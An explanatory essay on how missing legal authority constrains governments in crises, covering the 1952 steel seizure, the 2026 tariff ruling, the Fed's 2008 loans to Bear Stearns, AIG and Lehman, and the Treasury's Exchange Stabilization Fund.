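# When Governments Lack the Legal Power to Act in a Crisis: From the 2008 Bailouts to Advanced AI

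## What it means for a government to lack legal authority

Legal authority is a power to act that a constitution or statute gives to a particular official or body. Under the rule of law, an official who wants to lend public money, close a factory or take over a company must be able to point to such a grant, whereas private people may do whatever no law forbids. This requirement rarely matters in ordinary times, because legislatures wrote most of the grants long ago and officials work within them by habit. It becomes a problem when a large bank is about to fail or an infection is spreading and nobody can find a statute that fits. Officials then hold back, ask the legislature for a new law, or stretch the meaning of an old one. The same problem arose with artificial intelligence in 2026, when American officials set out to direct one private AI company and to take AI models offline, and needed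 a legal basis for each.

A classic American statement of the rule comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court case about President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson, who had been a president's legal adviser, wrote that the executive branch "possesses only delegated powers". He added that judges should read those powers with some generosity, so that they stay workable as times change. Most legal fights over crisis measures are about how far the delegated powers extend.

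### What a grant of power contains

A grant of power is usually narrower than the word "power" suggests, because Congress specifies who may act, what they may do, to whom, and under what conditions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, for example, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad. He may then investigate, regulate, block, compel, void or prohibit certain dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property.

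In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that "regulate" in that list did not let President Donald Trump put tariffs on imports from almost every country. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that each of the nine verbs covers a distinct kind of act and that none of them covers raising revenue. Defenders of the tariffs had argued that the law must allow tariffs because they lie between compelling and prohibiting, both of which it allows. Roberts answered that a tax differs from those acts in kind. So a president may have the power to block a shipment entirely and still lack the milder power to charge a ten percent tariff on it.

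Governments repeatedly do five kinds of things in crises: lend, spend, forbid, compel and seize. When a government lends, it provides public money that the recipient promises to repay. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes emergency loans under a single clause of its founding statute, Section 13(3). Money that is spent does not come back, and the US Constitution requires Congress to appropriate it. To forbid something, officials need a halt power, which lets them make a company stop. To compel something, they need a direction power, which lets them make a company act. A direction power is much harder to use than a halt power, because officials must specify the work and then rely on the company's own staff to carry it out. When a government seizes property, the owner has constitutional rights to due process and compensation.

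### Who answers the legal question

In the first hours of a crisis, lawyers inside the government judge whether it has the legal authority to act, usually starting with an agency's general counsel. Especially complex questions, and those on which two agencies disagree, typically go to the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and all executive agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page. Its advice is controlling within the executive branch. David Barron, then the office's acting head, wrote in the memorandum *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) that the office often has very little time and frequently gives its advice orally or by e-mail, and that it should warn its client when it could not review a question properly. On questions that courts are unlikely to reach, he wrote, the advice "may effectively be the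 final word on the controlling law".

Unlike a court, the office also tries to recommend a lawful alternative when its lawyers conclude that a plan is unlawful. In a crisis, the alternative may rest on an improvised legal theory, meaning a new reading of an existing law, made during the crisis to justify an act the law's drafters did not have in mind.

Formal opinions are only part of the legal advice the executive branch receives, and perhaps a shrinking part. In *The Law Presidents Make*, the legal scholar Daphna Renan (2017) argued that the quasi-judicial model had a brief heyday and had lost ground to informal advice, spread among many lawyers who work closely with policymakers. The president has also had firmer control over legal interpretation since February 2025, when the White House issued Executive Order 14215. The order makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney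 general binding on every executive branch employee, and no employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission. An agency lawyer with doubts about a crisis measure can presumably still voice them in private, but they cannot stop the agency once the president has settled the question.

Judges get involved later, and only if somebody brings them a case. George Washington asked the Supreme Court for a legal opinion in 1793, and the justices refused. Federal courts still give no advisory opinions, so an official cannot check a plan with a judge beforehand. The person who brings the case must also have the right to sue, known as standing. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* sets out three requirements. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be likely to suffer, a concrete injury of her own; the defendant must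 be the likely cause; and a ruling must be likely to remedy the injury. The plaintiffs in that case were doctors and medical associations who objected to looser rules for an abortion drug. They neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required nothing of them. They lost because they lacked standing, and the Court did not rule on whether the agency had acted lawfully.

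The limits on who can sue therefore make some crisis measures much easier to challenge in court than others. A company ordered to do something, or to stop, can almost always sue, because the order itself is the injury. A rescue loan orders nobody to do anything, so a competitor might be able to sue by showing that it lost business because of the loan, but a citizen who merely thinks the loan illegal cannot. It is usually harder still to sue over a government's failure to regulate somebody else. When their legal authority is doubtful, officials are thus less likely to lose in court for lending money than for forbidding something, and one would expect them to be more willing to lend.

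A plaintiff who gets into court can ask the judge to declare the act unlawful and to issue an injunction, an order that the government stop. If waiting for the full trial would do lasting damage, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks or days, though a higher court can suspend it just as quickly. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* that judges probably may not block a policy for the whole country, and may go only as far as the plaintiffs need. Mila Sohoni (2026) points out that many routes to broad relief remain available, including class actions and suits by states. Judges may also still be able to vacate, or cancel, an agency's action for everyone, a question the majority expressly left undecided, as Just Security's *Pathways to “universal” relief after Trump v. CASA* explains. These limits don't make much difference to an order against a single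 company, because blocking the order for that company blocks it entirely.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Late in 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union disagreed over a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body, but its recommendations did not settle it. On 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

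The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Two statutes allowed the president to seize property, but the government's lawyers admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either. One was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense-related orders first and steer industrial supply. The lawyers called its seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". They relied instead on an "inherent power" of the president to prevent a national catastrophe. A district judge rejected the claim on 30 April and ordered Sawyer to end the seizure, but the appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled against Truman, six to three, on 2 June, after the government had held the mills for 55 days.

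Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act of Congress gave it, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow emergency seizures in labor disputes. Black found that the Constitution did not give it either, because taking private property to keep production going is a job for lawmakers, even in wartime.

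Lawyers now cite Jackson's separate opinion more often, since it supplies a method. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president works in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome there is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
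- When the act conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold the act only if Congress has no say in the matter at all.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already set out several ways to take over industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them.

The ruling is less absolute than Black's opinion suggests. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed procedures for this type of crisis. Clark thought that where Congress had prescribed none, the president's power to act would depend on how grave the situation was. Three dissenters would have upheld the seizure, so four of the nine justices accepted that a president has some emergency power without a statute. Justice Harold Burton left open whether a president would have such power if an attack were imminent. Jackson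 was not persuaded that the country needed it. He observed that Congress can pass emergency statutes that lie dormant until needed, and that the attorney general had counted 99 of them in 1939.

### The major questions doctrine

Even when a government can point to a statute, it may lose in court if the statute does not clearly cover the act. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for acts of vast economic or political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not give an agency the power to move the whole country away from coal. A year later it held that the power to "waive or modify" did not include canceling $430 billion of student debt. Courts are especially hesitant when an agency extends its reach in a new direction, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major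 Questions Doctrine* (2026). An analysis of the tariff opinions, published on the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog Notice & Comment, concluded that for a majority of the current justices, significance alone does not trigger the doctrine.

An improvised legal theory is close to the worst case under such a rule, because it is new by definition and the stakes are usually enormous. The government argued in the tariff case that emergency statutes should be exempt because they are meant to leave room for unforeseen events. Roberts rejected this, quoting Jackson's suspicion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion, so it lacks a majority. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute and saw no need for the doctrine. But Roberts noted that the Supreme Court had already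 rejected a nearly identical argument over student debt, so a cautious government lawyer would assume that no exception exists.

### When missing authority is a binding constraint

A constraint is binding if officials would have acted differently without it. A lack of legal authority can bind by blocking an act, or by delaying it while officials wait for a legislature. It can also lead officials to act in a worse way, as when the US government based a pandemic ban on evictions on an old public health statute. Sometimes it does not bind, and officials cite it afterwards to explain a decision they made for other reasons.

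The test has two parts: what the officials would have done with a clear power, and whether the record shows that the law changed their choice. The strongest evidence dates from before the outcome, such as drafts of a plan that lawyers stopped, a request to the legislature, or a search for other statutes. Later testimony is weaker because officials can deflect blame for a disaster by saying they had no power to act. That is why people still dispute officials' claim that they could not lawfully have saved the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008.

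Truman lacked the legal power to seize the steel mills, but he seized them anyway on 8 April 1952 and held them until the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. The companies got their mills back, the workers walked out, and the strike lasted 53 days. The tariffs of 2025 followed a similar course over a much longer period, with about a year between the first of them and the ruling against them. Even that ruling constrained the president only partly, since he reimposed some tariffs under other statutes. Opponents are challenging those tariffs in court too.

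If Truman had instead let the strike begin in April and pleaded that he had no power to prevent it, he would have been right that he could not lawfully seize the mills as he did. But he had other tools to keep steel flowing. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have sought an injunction sending the strikers back for 80 days. Congress had passed that law over his veto and it had a reputation as anti-labor, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He mainly lacked the will to use it. In fairness to him, a board of inquiry had to report before any injunction, so the procedure could not have stopped a strike that was hours away, and the union had already put off its strike for 99 days while the Wage Stabilization Board worked. But he could have started the procedure earlier.

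A government can also fail to act because it lacks money or information, and from outside this looks the same as lacking legal authority. A finance ministry may have the authority to guarantee a bank's debts but not enough money to make the guarantee credible. A regulator may have the power to shut a plant but not know that the plant is leaking. A new statute would help neither unless it also provided funds or imposed a duty to report.

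The public record is often thin, especially when the law stopped an agency from acting unlawfully. The Office of Legal Counsel says it may keep its advice confidential when, for example, it finds a proposed act unlawful and the agency drops the plan, so the public may never learn of the refusal. The cases available for study are therefore mostly those in which officials went ahead, or in which something went so badly wrong that an inquiry later obtained the papers.

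## Federal Reserve emergency loans in 2008: AIG rescued, Lehman Brothers not

In September 2008 two large American financial firms ran out of cash within days of each other. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve (the Fed) agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG). Since that October, Fed officials have said that they could legally lend to AIG but not to Lehman, because only AIG could offer enough security for a loan. Critics think the officials chose to let Lehman fail and found the legal reason afterwards.

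The decision fell to the Fed because almost no one else in Washington had a suitable power. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018) review the alternatives in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*. The president could close all the banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission could halt trading in shares, and the Treasury controlled a fund of about $50 billion meant for stabilizing the dollar. No U.S. agency could buy bad assets or put capital into a failing firm, as the governments of Britain, Switzerland and France could. All three writers are defending their own work, since they were the general counsels of the Fed's Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, but nobody seems to dispute this part of their account. For a firm that took no deposits, the only tool was Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act.

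### Section 13(3) as it stood in 2008

Congress added the clause in 1932, during the Great Depression, so that the Fed could lend to borrowers other than banks. The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, and the clause split the decision between them. The Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (2015) reproduces the text in force in 2008. It set these conditions:

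- The circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent".
- At least five members of the seven-member Board had to vote for the loan.
- The Reserve Bank had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.
- Somebody had to endorse the loan, which works like a guarantee, or the borrower had to secure it "to the satisfaction of the Federal reserve bank".
- The interest rate had to be one "fixed with a view of accommodating commerce and business".

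The Board could also attach limitations and restrictions of its own.

Almost everyone agrees that the circumstances of 2008 were unusual and exigent. Fed lawyers applied the phrase to the economy as a whole, as Congress had understood it in 1932, and did not make a separate finding for each borrower. The five-vote rule was harder to meet. When the investment bank Bear Stearns needed money on 14 March 2008, two Board seats were vacant and one governor was traveling and could not be reached. The lawyers relied on a provision Congress had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that allowed a unanimous vote of the available members when fewer than five could take part. The Board approved the loan by four votes to none.

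It was the first such loan since the 1930s, when the Fed made 123 of them to borrowers that included a typewriter maker, a vegetable grower and a winery. In 1991, after the stock market crash of 1987, Congress removed the clause's requirement that a borrower's notes serve agricultural, industrial or commercial purposes, so that the Fed could lend to securities dealers. The law therefore clearly allowed the Fed to lend to an investment bank, and lawyers did not need a new theory to justify it.

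The condition about security was the hard one because the clause named no amount. A precursor bill, which would have given the lending power to a different agency, required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured. Section 13(3) omits those words, but Alvarez and colleagues read a similar limit into it. They argue that Congress authorized credit, and that money the lender does not expect to get back is partly a gift, so a Reserve Bank had to reasonably believe it would recover the full amount from the borrower or the collateral. The economist Laurence Ball (2018), in *The Legal Criteria for Fed Assistance*, reports that Alvarez gave the same test to the official inquiry into the crisis, saying that the lender must be fairly sure of repayment. This reading is sensible, though it leaves the Reserve Bank to decide whether the test has been met.

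### Lending to a company that buys

In March 2008, JPMorgan Chase agreed to take over Bear Stearns, but it did not want about $30 billion of the firm's mortgage-related assets. The Fed could lend against such assets but had no power to buy them. Its lawyers worked around this limit by using a special company.

The New York Fed set up Maiden Lane LLC and lent it about $28.8 billion. JPMorgan lent it another $1 billion. Maiden Lane used the money to buy the assets, which served as collateral for the Fed's loan. The Fed managed the company and could wait for prices to recover before selling. The proceeds would repay the Fed first and JPMorgan second, and the Fed would take a share of anything left over.

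On paper this was a secured loan to a corporation, which Section 13(3) allowed. But the Fed came close to owning the portfolio, because it had put up about 97 percent of the price, controlled the sale, and stood to lose money if the assets fell short by more than $1 billion. The lawyers relied on a clause giving Reserve Banks the "incidental powers" they need for the business of banking, and they regarded running the company as incidental to making the loan. In one case the Fed became an outright owner, when it foreclosed on a loan secured by a shopping mall in Oklahoma City, as the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown recounts in Notice & Comment's *Why the Fed’s Assertion that a Lehman Bailout Would Have Been Illegal*.

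Officials could reply that they expected full repayment and received it, with interest. The Fed used two more such companies for AIG, and the three together brought in several billion dollars more than the loans required. But repayment does not show that the method was lawful, and no judge ruled on the question. JPMorgan and AIG had no reason to complain, and hardly anyone else had the right to sue.

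The Treasury's part in the Bear Stearns loan shows how little it could do without Congress. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent the New York Fed a letter acknowledging that any loss would reduce the profits it passed on to the government, which would have happened without the letter. Many people took the letter for a guarantee. In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz write that they know of no authority that would have let officials commit federal money to an insolvent firm without Congress.

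At the same time, the New York Fed opened a second channel, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility. It offered large securities dealers overnight loans in exchange for a specified range of collateral, according to the *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up. The New York Fed also began daily monitoring inside the investment banks, including Lehman. Both steps bear on what the Fed could have done and known six months later.

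### The AIG loan and the 79.9 percent stake

AIG told the New York Fed on Friday 12 September that it needed between $13 billion and $18 billion. By the end of the weekend the figure had risen to over $75 billion. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve Board approved a loan of up to $85 billion, secured partly by shares in AIG's healthy insurance subsidiaries. The interest rate was 12 percent, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley were paying about 3.5 percent or less. AIG also had to replace its chief executive and hand over 79.9 percent of its equity. All but one of its directors preferred these terms to bankruptcy.

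Few people doubt that the Fed could make the loan, but its power to take shares in return was doubtful, since Section 13(3) mentions an interest rate and not shares. Messages that came out at the later trial show that the government's lawyers were uneasy. The day after the Board approved the terms, a lawyer at Davis Polk, the New York Fed's outside law firm, wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", and wondered who would challenge it. On 21 September Alvarez told Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, that owning the stock would not work for the Fed, "trust or no trust". A month later Baxter agreed in writing that the Fed had no power to hold AIG shares.

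Baxter's solution was a trust in which three trustees would own the shares for the benefit of the Treasury, so that neither the Treasury nor the Fed held them directly. The messages are unusually good evidence of how a legal limit affected a decision, because the lawyers wrote them at the time and never expected to publish them. However, they concern who could hold the shares, not the broader question of whether the Fed could demand them. The limit changed how the shares were held, but the government still got its 79.9 percent stake.

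### Starr International v. United States

One of AIG's largest shareholders was Starr International, a company controlled by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg. In 2011, Starr sued for more than $40 billion on behalf of itself and about 275,000 other shareholders. It argued that the government's stake in AIG was either an illegal exaction, meaning property that officials demand without authority, or a taking that required compensation.

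After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the government had acted unlawfully. He reasoned that interest was the only payment Congress had provided for in exchange for a Section 13(3) loan. In his view, incidental powers help an agency do what Congress has authorized, but they don't allow it to take over a company. He dismissed the trust as "a classic elevation of form over substance" because the New York Fed chose the trustees and they served only the Treasury's interests. AIG's directors had accepted the terms, but he found that a private party cannot make an illegal demand legal by agreeing to it.

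Wheeler then awarded the shareholders nothing, although by his count the government had made $22.7 billion from its stake in AIG. The law compensates owners only for what they lost, and without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would almost certainly have been worthless. He called the outcome troubling because officials who save a firm from bankruptcy can disregard the conditions of Section 13(3) without ever having to pay damages. In Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency*, Philip Wallach, a scholar of the legal response to the crisis, called the ruling an unprecedented rebuke but expected it to have little effect.

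In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit vacated the 2015 finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. The court held that the shareholders had no right to sue over the government's stake in AIG. If AIG had given up its shares too cheaply, the claim belonged to AIG itself, which the loan had saved and whose board had already declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2018.

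One appeals judge, Evan Wallach (not Philip Wallach), did address the legal question. He would have upheld the stake because the statute let a Reserve Bank choose the form of its security and lenders often take equity. He also faulted Wheeler for relying on draft memoranda that Alvarez had not approved and had partly struck out. His main argument is obviously weak in one respect, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, but AIG repaid its loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees and the government still kept the shares and sold them. Alvarez and colleagues argue more convincingly that the shares were a fee for taking a large risk. Ordinary national banks are allowed to take a stake in a borrower's profits for the same reason. But they may accept stock warrants only if they do not exercise them, which gives them far less than voting control of an insurer.

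### Why officials said they could not lend to Lehman

Only the security condition was at issue in Lehman's case. The British bank Barclays was close to buying the firm, but on Sunday 14 September it said it could not guarantee Lehman's trading debts until its shareholders had voted, which would take weeks. Someone else had to guarantee them in the meantime. The general counsels say they considered an open-ended Fed guarantee and a loan large enough to keep Lehman running, and concluded that Section 13(3) permitted neither. Nobody was willing to endorse Lehman's debts, and other firms that had studied its accounts over the weekend reported large hidden losses. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told the FCIC in 2010 that he could have saved Lehman only "by breaking the law".

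The officials have a strong point about the guarantee, because no finite amount of collateral can fully secure an unlimited promise. They also did lend where they saw good collateral. Lehman's parent company went bankrupt, but its New York securities dealer stayed open for several days on Fed loans of $20 billion to $28 billion. That dealer owed $87 billion in overnight borrowing, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, and officials feared what its sudden failure would do to markets. Their treatment of the two Lehman companies is at least consistent with a rule about collateral.

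A loan to the parent company is different because one can compare its size with the assets backing it.

### Ball's evidence

In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) made that comparison using papers that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy had obtained by subpoena. He concluded that the Fed had the legal authority to save Lehman, and that it held back for reasons other than a belief that it lacked this authority.

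The first conclusion rests on Lehman's balance sheet. Suppose the worst possible run, in which Lehman cannot sell anything and has to repay at once every debt except unsecured bonds with at least a year to go. Call its assets A, its total liabilities L and those long-term bonds D. The firm must borrow L − D, and once it has paid off its other lenders it can pledge all of A. The spare collateral is then

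A − (L − D) = (A − L) + D,

which is the firm's net worth plus its long-term bonds. Ball put both assets and liabilities at about $570 billion and the bonds at $115 billion. Lehman would have needed $455 billion and would have had $115 billion of collateral to spare.

He thought a far smaller loan would have been enough. After examining how cash was leaving the firm, he estimated that $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months, and that it held at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted. In a chapter of his later book, *Lehman’s Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (2018), he estimated that Lehman needed $84 billion and had at least $114 billion of acceptable collateral, a somewhat narrower margin but still more than a third of the loan. Since the facility already existed, the Board probably did not need to vote again.

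These numbers can show that a careful lender could have been satisfied, but Ball had years to work on the accounts, and the New York Fed may not have known as much that Sunday. Still, its staff had been inside Lehman since March and had spent months studying how the firm might run out of cash and how the Fed might respond.

Ball bases his second conclusion on the record of the staff's discussions up to 13 September, in which he found little about whether Lehman had enough collateral and nothing about legal obstacles under Section 13(3). The legal explanation also came late. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. On 7 October he said for the first time that the collateral had been inadequate, and he later told the FCIC that he regretted not having been more straightforward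 in September. When the FCIC asked him in writing for the dollar amount of the shortfall, he did not supply it. Baxter told the FCIC that the Fed had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company.

Officials also made it harder for Lehman to stay open. They refused to let its London dealer borrow from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, but a week later they let the London dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. They told Lehman's New York dealer that it could pledge only assets it had held on the previous Friday, so it could not gather collateral from the rest of the group. In a VoxEU article, Ball added that the Fed took more risk with AIG, because privately held insurance companies are hard to value. He thinks that Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman, that politics influenced it, and that nobody foresaw how much damage the bankruptcy would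 do.

PBS's *Six years after Lehman, debating Fed independence and bank insolvency* cites two unnamed Fed officials who spoke to *The New York Times*. One said the lawyers had never told them they couldn't save Lehman. The other called it "a policy and political decision, not a legal decision". Anonymous recollections are weak evidence by themselves, but these fit the papers.

The gap in the record is the strongest part of Ball's case. It is not conclusive, because lawyers may have given their advice orally, but staff worked on exactly this danger for months and documented many other aspects of it. If lawyers had thought the statute ruled out a loan, somebody would probably have mentioned it in writing.

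### The replies

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz doubt that Lehman was solvent, meaning that its assets were worth more than its debts. Ball had estimated its net worth at between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz consider that very optimistic, because Lehman had shown its books to possible investors around the world and found no buyer other than Barclays. They prefer an estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon, who put Lehman's net worth at between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. Their earlier Money and Banking post, *A note on the lender of last resort*, cited a report that creditors would recover 26.9 cents on the dollar. That figure must partly reflect the damage done by the bankruptcy, so it is a poor guide to what Lehman was worth the day before it filed.

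The higher loss estimates would seriously weaken Ball's worst-case calculation. By his own arithmetic, the collateral covers the loan only if Lehman's net worth is above minus $115 billion, and most of Cline and Gagnon's range lies below that. The estimates matter less to the case for the $88 billion loan, because a secured lender is paid first from particular assets, even if the borrower as a whole is insolvent. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz object to such loans because money owed to bondholders protects the Fed, and they argue that elected officials should decide who bears losses. This is a good argument against making the loan but a weaker legal argument, since Section 13(3) had no solvency test in 2008, and the two economists say they lack the expertise to judge strict questions of legality.

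The dispute over the statute is mostly between Conti-Brown and Philip Wallach. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again* quotes Conti-Brown calling the claim of a legal barrier "pure spin". He thinks Congress gave the Fed wide discretion and limited it by requiring five governors to agree that there was an emergency and the Reserve Bank to agree to the security. If a Reserve Bank had refused, the loan would have been illegal. The New York Fed was free to accept or reject Lehman's collateral, so in his view officials made a choice, though he is not sure it was the wrong one given what they knew.

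Wallach, in *Lehman the Lemon, or Lehman the Forsaken*, answered that this would let the Fed hand out public money as if it were a legislature. Like most observers, he reads the clause as allowing the Fed to lend only against collateral that it genuinely believes to be sound. He grants that courts were unlikely to enforce this limit, but argues that it still mattered because both the limit and the fear of losing public legitimacy if a loan went bad shaped what officials were willing to consider. The Fed had shown some willingness to help Barclays buy Lehman, so it had not resolved to stay out. But officials might well, for policy reasons alone, support a sale and refuse a loan when there was no buyer.

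Conti-Brown and Wallach disagree less than they seem to. Conti-Brown accepts that a Reserve Bank that expects no repayment is not "satisfied", and Wallach accepts that judging collateral in a panic takes discretion. If the legal test is the lender's own honest judgment, then the claim that the law forbade the loan means that the New York Fed assessed the collateral and judged it inadequate. The officials need some record of that judgment, and they have not produced one. Alvarez and colleagues restated their position in 2018, two years after Ball published his figures. They wrote of "strong doubt" about the collateral but still gave no amount.

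The Fed also interpreted its security requirement more flexibly a few weeks later. In October 2008 it began financing commercial paper, which is short-term debt that large companies issue, often without collateral. Its lawyers decided that an insurance pool funded by fees from the issuers, together with the companies' own promises to pay, was sufficient security. The risks differed from those of lending to Lehman, since these companies were highly rated and losses would be spread across many of them. Even so, this flexibility is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed legal limit had prevented the Fed from lending to Lehman in September.

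Some would say that a central bank should act in such a case whether or not the law allows it. According to Equitable Growth, the Bank of England repeatedly broke the limits of its 1844 charter in financial panics, and ministers let it. Robert Peel, the prime minister behind the charter, had expected someone to take responsibility for breaking the limits in a crisis. He preferred this to a written emergency power that bankers would come to count on. Bernanke refused to exceed his legal authority, at least by his later account.

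The security condition probably did not decide Lehman's fate. Baxter's testimony suggests that officials would not have lent to the parent company even with a clearer power, and no evidence from the time shows that they changed their minds because of the law. A narrower version of their defense is more convincing, because the government had no power to put capital into Lehman or to wind it down in an orderly way outside bankruptcy, and a loan would have solved neither problem. Within days of Lehman's failure, officials asked Congress for the power to buy troubled assets, and they got it in October.

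### Dodd-Frank and the facilities of 2020

Congress rewrote Section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed may now make emergency loans only through programs with broad-based eligibility, meant to support the financial system. It may not lend to a failing firm to save it from insolvency, or take assets off such a firm's books. The collateral must be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses, and the secretary of the Treasury must approve each program. In exchange, Congress created a procedure for closing a large financial firm that is not a bank, at the industry's expense.

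These limits would have prevented the loans to AIG and Bear Stearns. They affect Ball's plan for Lehman less directly, because it relied on a facility open to all the large dealers. They would still have required the Treasury's agreement and barred lending to insolvent firms. Equitable Growth doubted that the new wording much reduced the Fed's discretion. In 2015 the Fed narrowed that discretion somewhat with a rule that at least five firms must be eligible for any program. Alvarez and colleagues think Congress went too far, and would prefer broad emergency powers with strict rules about who must approve their use.

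The amended clause had its first large test in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic froze credit markets. Within days, the Fed reopened several of its 2008 facilities, including those for commercial paper and securities dealers. It then went well beyond them to finance companies, cities and states. For corporate bonds, it used the method of Maiden Lane, lending to a special company that bought the bonds. The Treasury put in the money that would absorb the first losses, as JPMorgan had done in 2008. It drew at first on its fund for steadying the dollar, which it had also used to guarantee money market funds that year. On 27 March, Congress passed the CARES Act, which provided up to $454 billion to back such facilities. Dodd-Frank had barely slowed the Fed where whole markets were in trouble and the Treasury was willing to share the risk.

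For rescues of particular firms, the CARES Act set aside a further $46 billion for the Treasury itself to lend to airlines and to companies important to national security. In most cases, the act required the Treasury to take warrants, shares or debt in return. In July 2020 the Treasury agreed to lend $700 million to the trucking company YRC and received 29.6 percent of its stock. This time the act explicitly authorized the Treasury to take equity, so nobody had to infer that power from a power to lend.

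## The Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund: Mexico in 1995 and money market funds in 2008

The roughly $50 billion that the Treasury controlled in 2008 was in the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to steady the dollar. Brookings' *What is the Exchange Stabilization Fund?* (2020) explains that a Treasury secretary can normally spend only what Congress has appropriated, but needs only the president's consent to use this fund. Officials have therefore turned to it when Congress was unwilling to act or too slow. In 1995 they used it to lend to Mexico, which the statute fairly clearly allowed. In 2008 they used it to guarantee American money market funds, for which they had to improvise a legal theory.

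### What the statute allows

The Gold Reserve Act of January 1934 raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. This gave the government a large paper profit on its gold, and Congress put $2 billion of it into the new Exchange Stabilization Fund. The Roosevelt administration worried that a similar British fund might manipulate exchange rates and wanted the means to counter it, according to the Cleveland Fed's *A New Role for the Exchange Stabilization Fund*. Trading against currency speculators takes secrecy and speed, so Congress left the fund out of the yearly budget and gave the Treasury secretary full control of it. In 1945 the government spent $1.8 billion of the original money on its subscription to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in currency crises. The stabilization fund keeps whatever it earns, and Congress has never capped its size.

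The 1934 act gave the fund one purpose, "stabilizing the exchange value of the dollar". By the mid-1970s the major currencies floated and the dollar had no fixed value to defend, so in 1976 Congress deleted those words. The secretary may now "deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities" as he considers necessary, provided his dealings are consistent with American obligations in the IMF on "orderly exchange arrangements and a stable system of exchange rates" (31 U.S.C. 5302(b)). In 1977 Congress limited loans and credits to foreign borrowers to six months in any twelve, unless the president tells Congress in writing that unique or emergency circumstances make a longer period necessary.

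The 1976 change loosened the law more than it may seem to. Before it, a critic could ask whether a loan served the dollar. Now a transaction only has to be consistent with a set of vague international promises, such as IMF members' undertaking to foster orderly economic and financial conditions. Very little that a Treasury secretary might want to do in a crisis would be inconsistent with that. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026), written by the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, describes the result as "almost unlimited authority".

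The secretary is also hard to overrule. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020) points out that by statute his decisions are final and no other government official may review them. This may also rule out review by judges, but the question would rarely matter because hardly anyone has the right to sue over a rescue loan. Congress receives monthly and annual reports, but only after the money has gone out. As of April 2026, the Treasury had not published the legally required audited report for fiscal year 2025.

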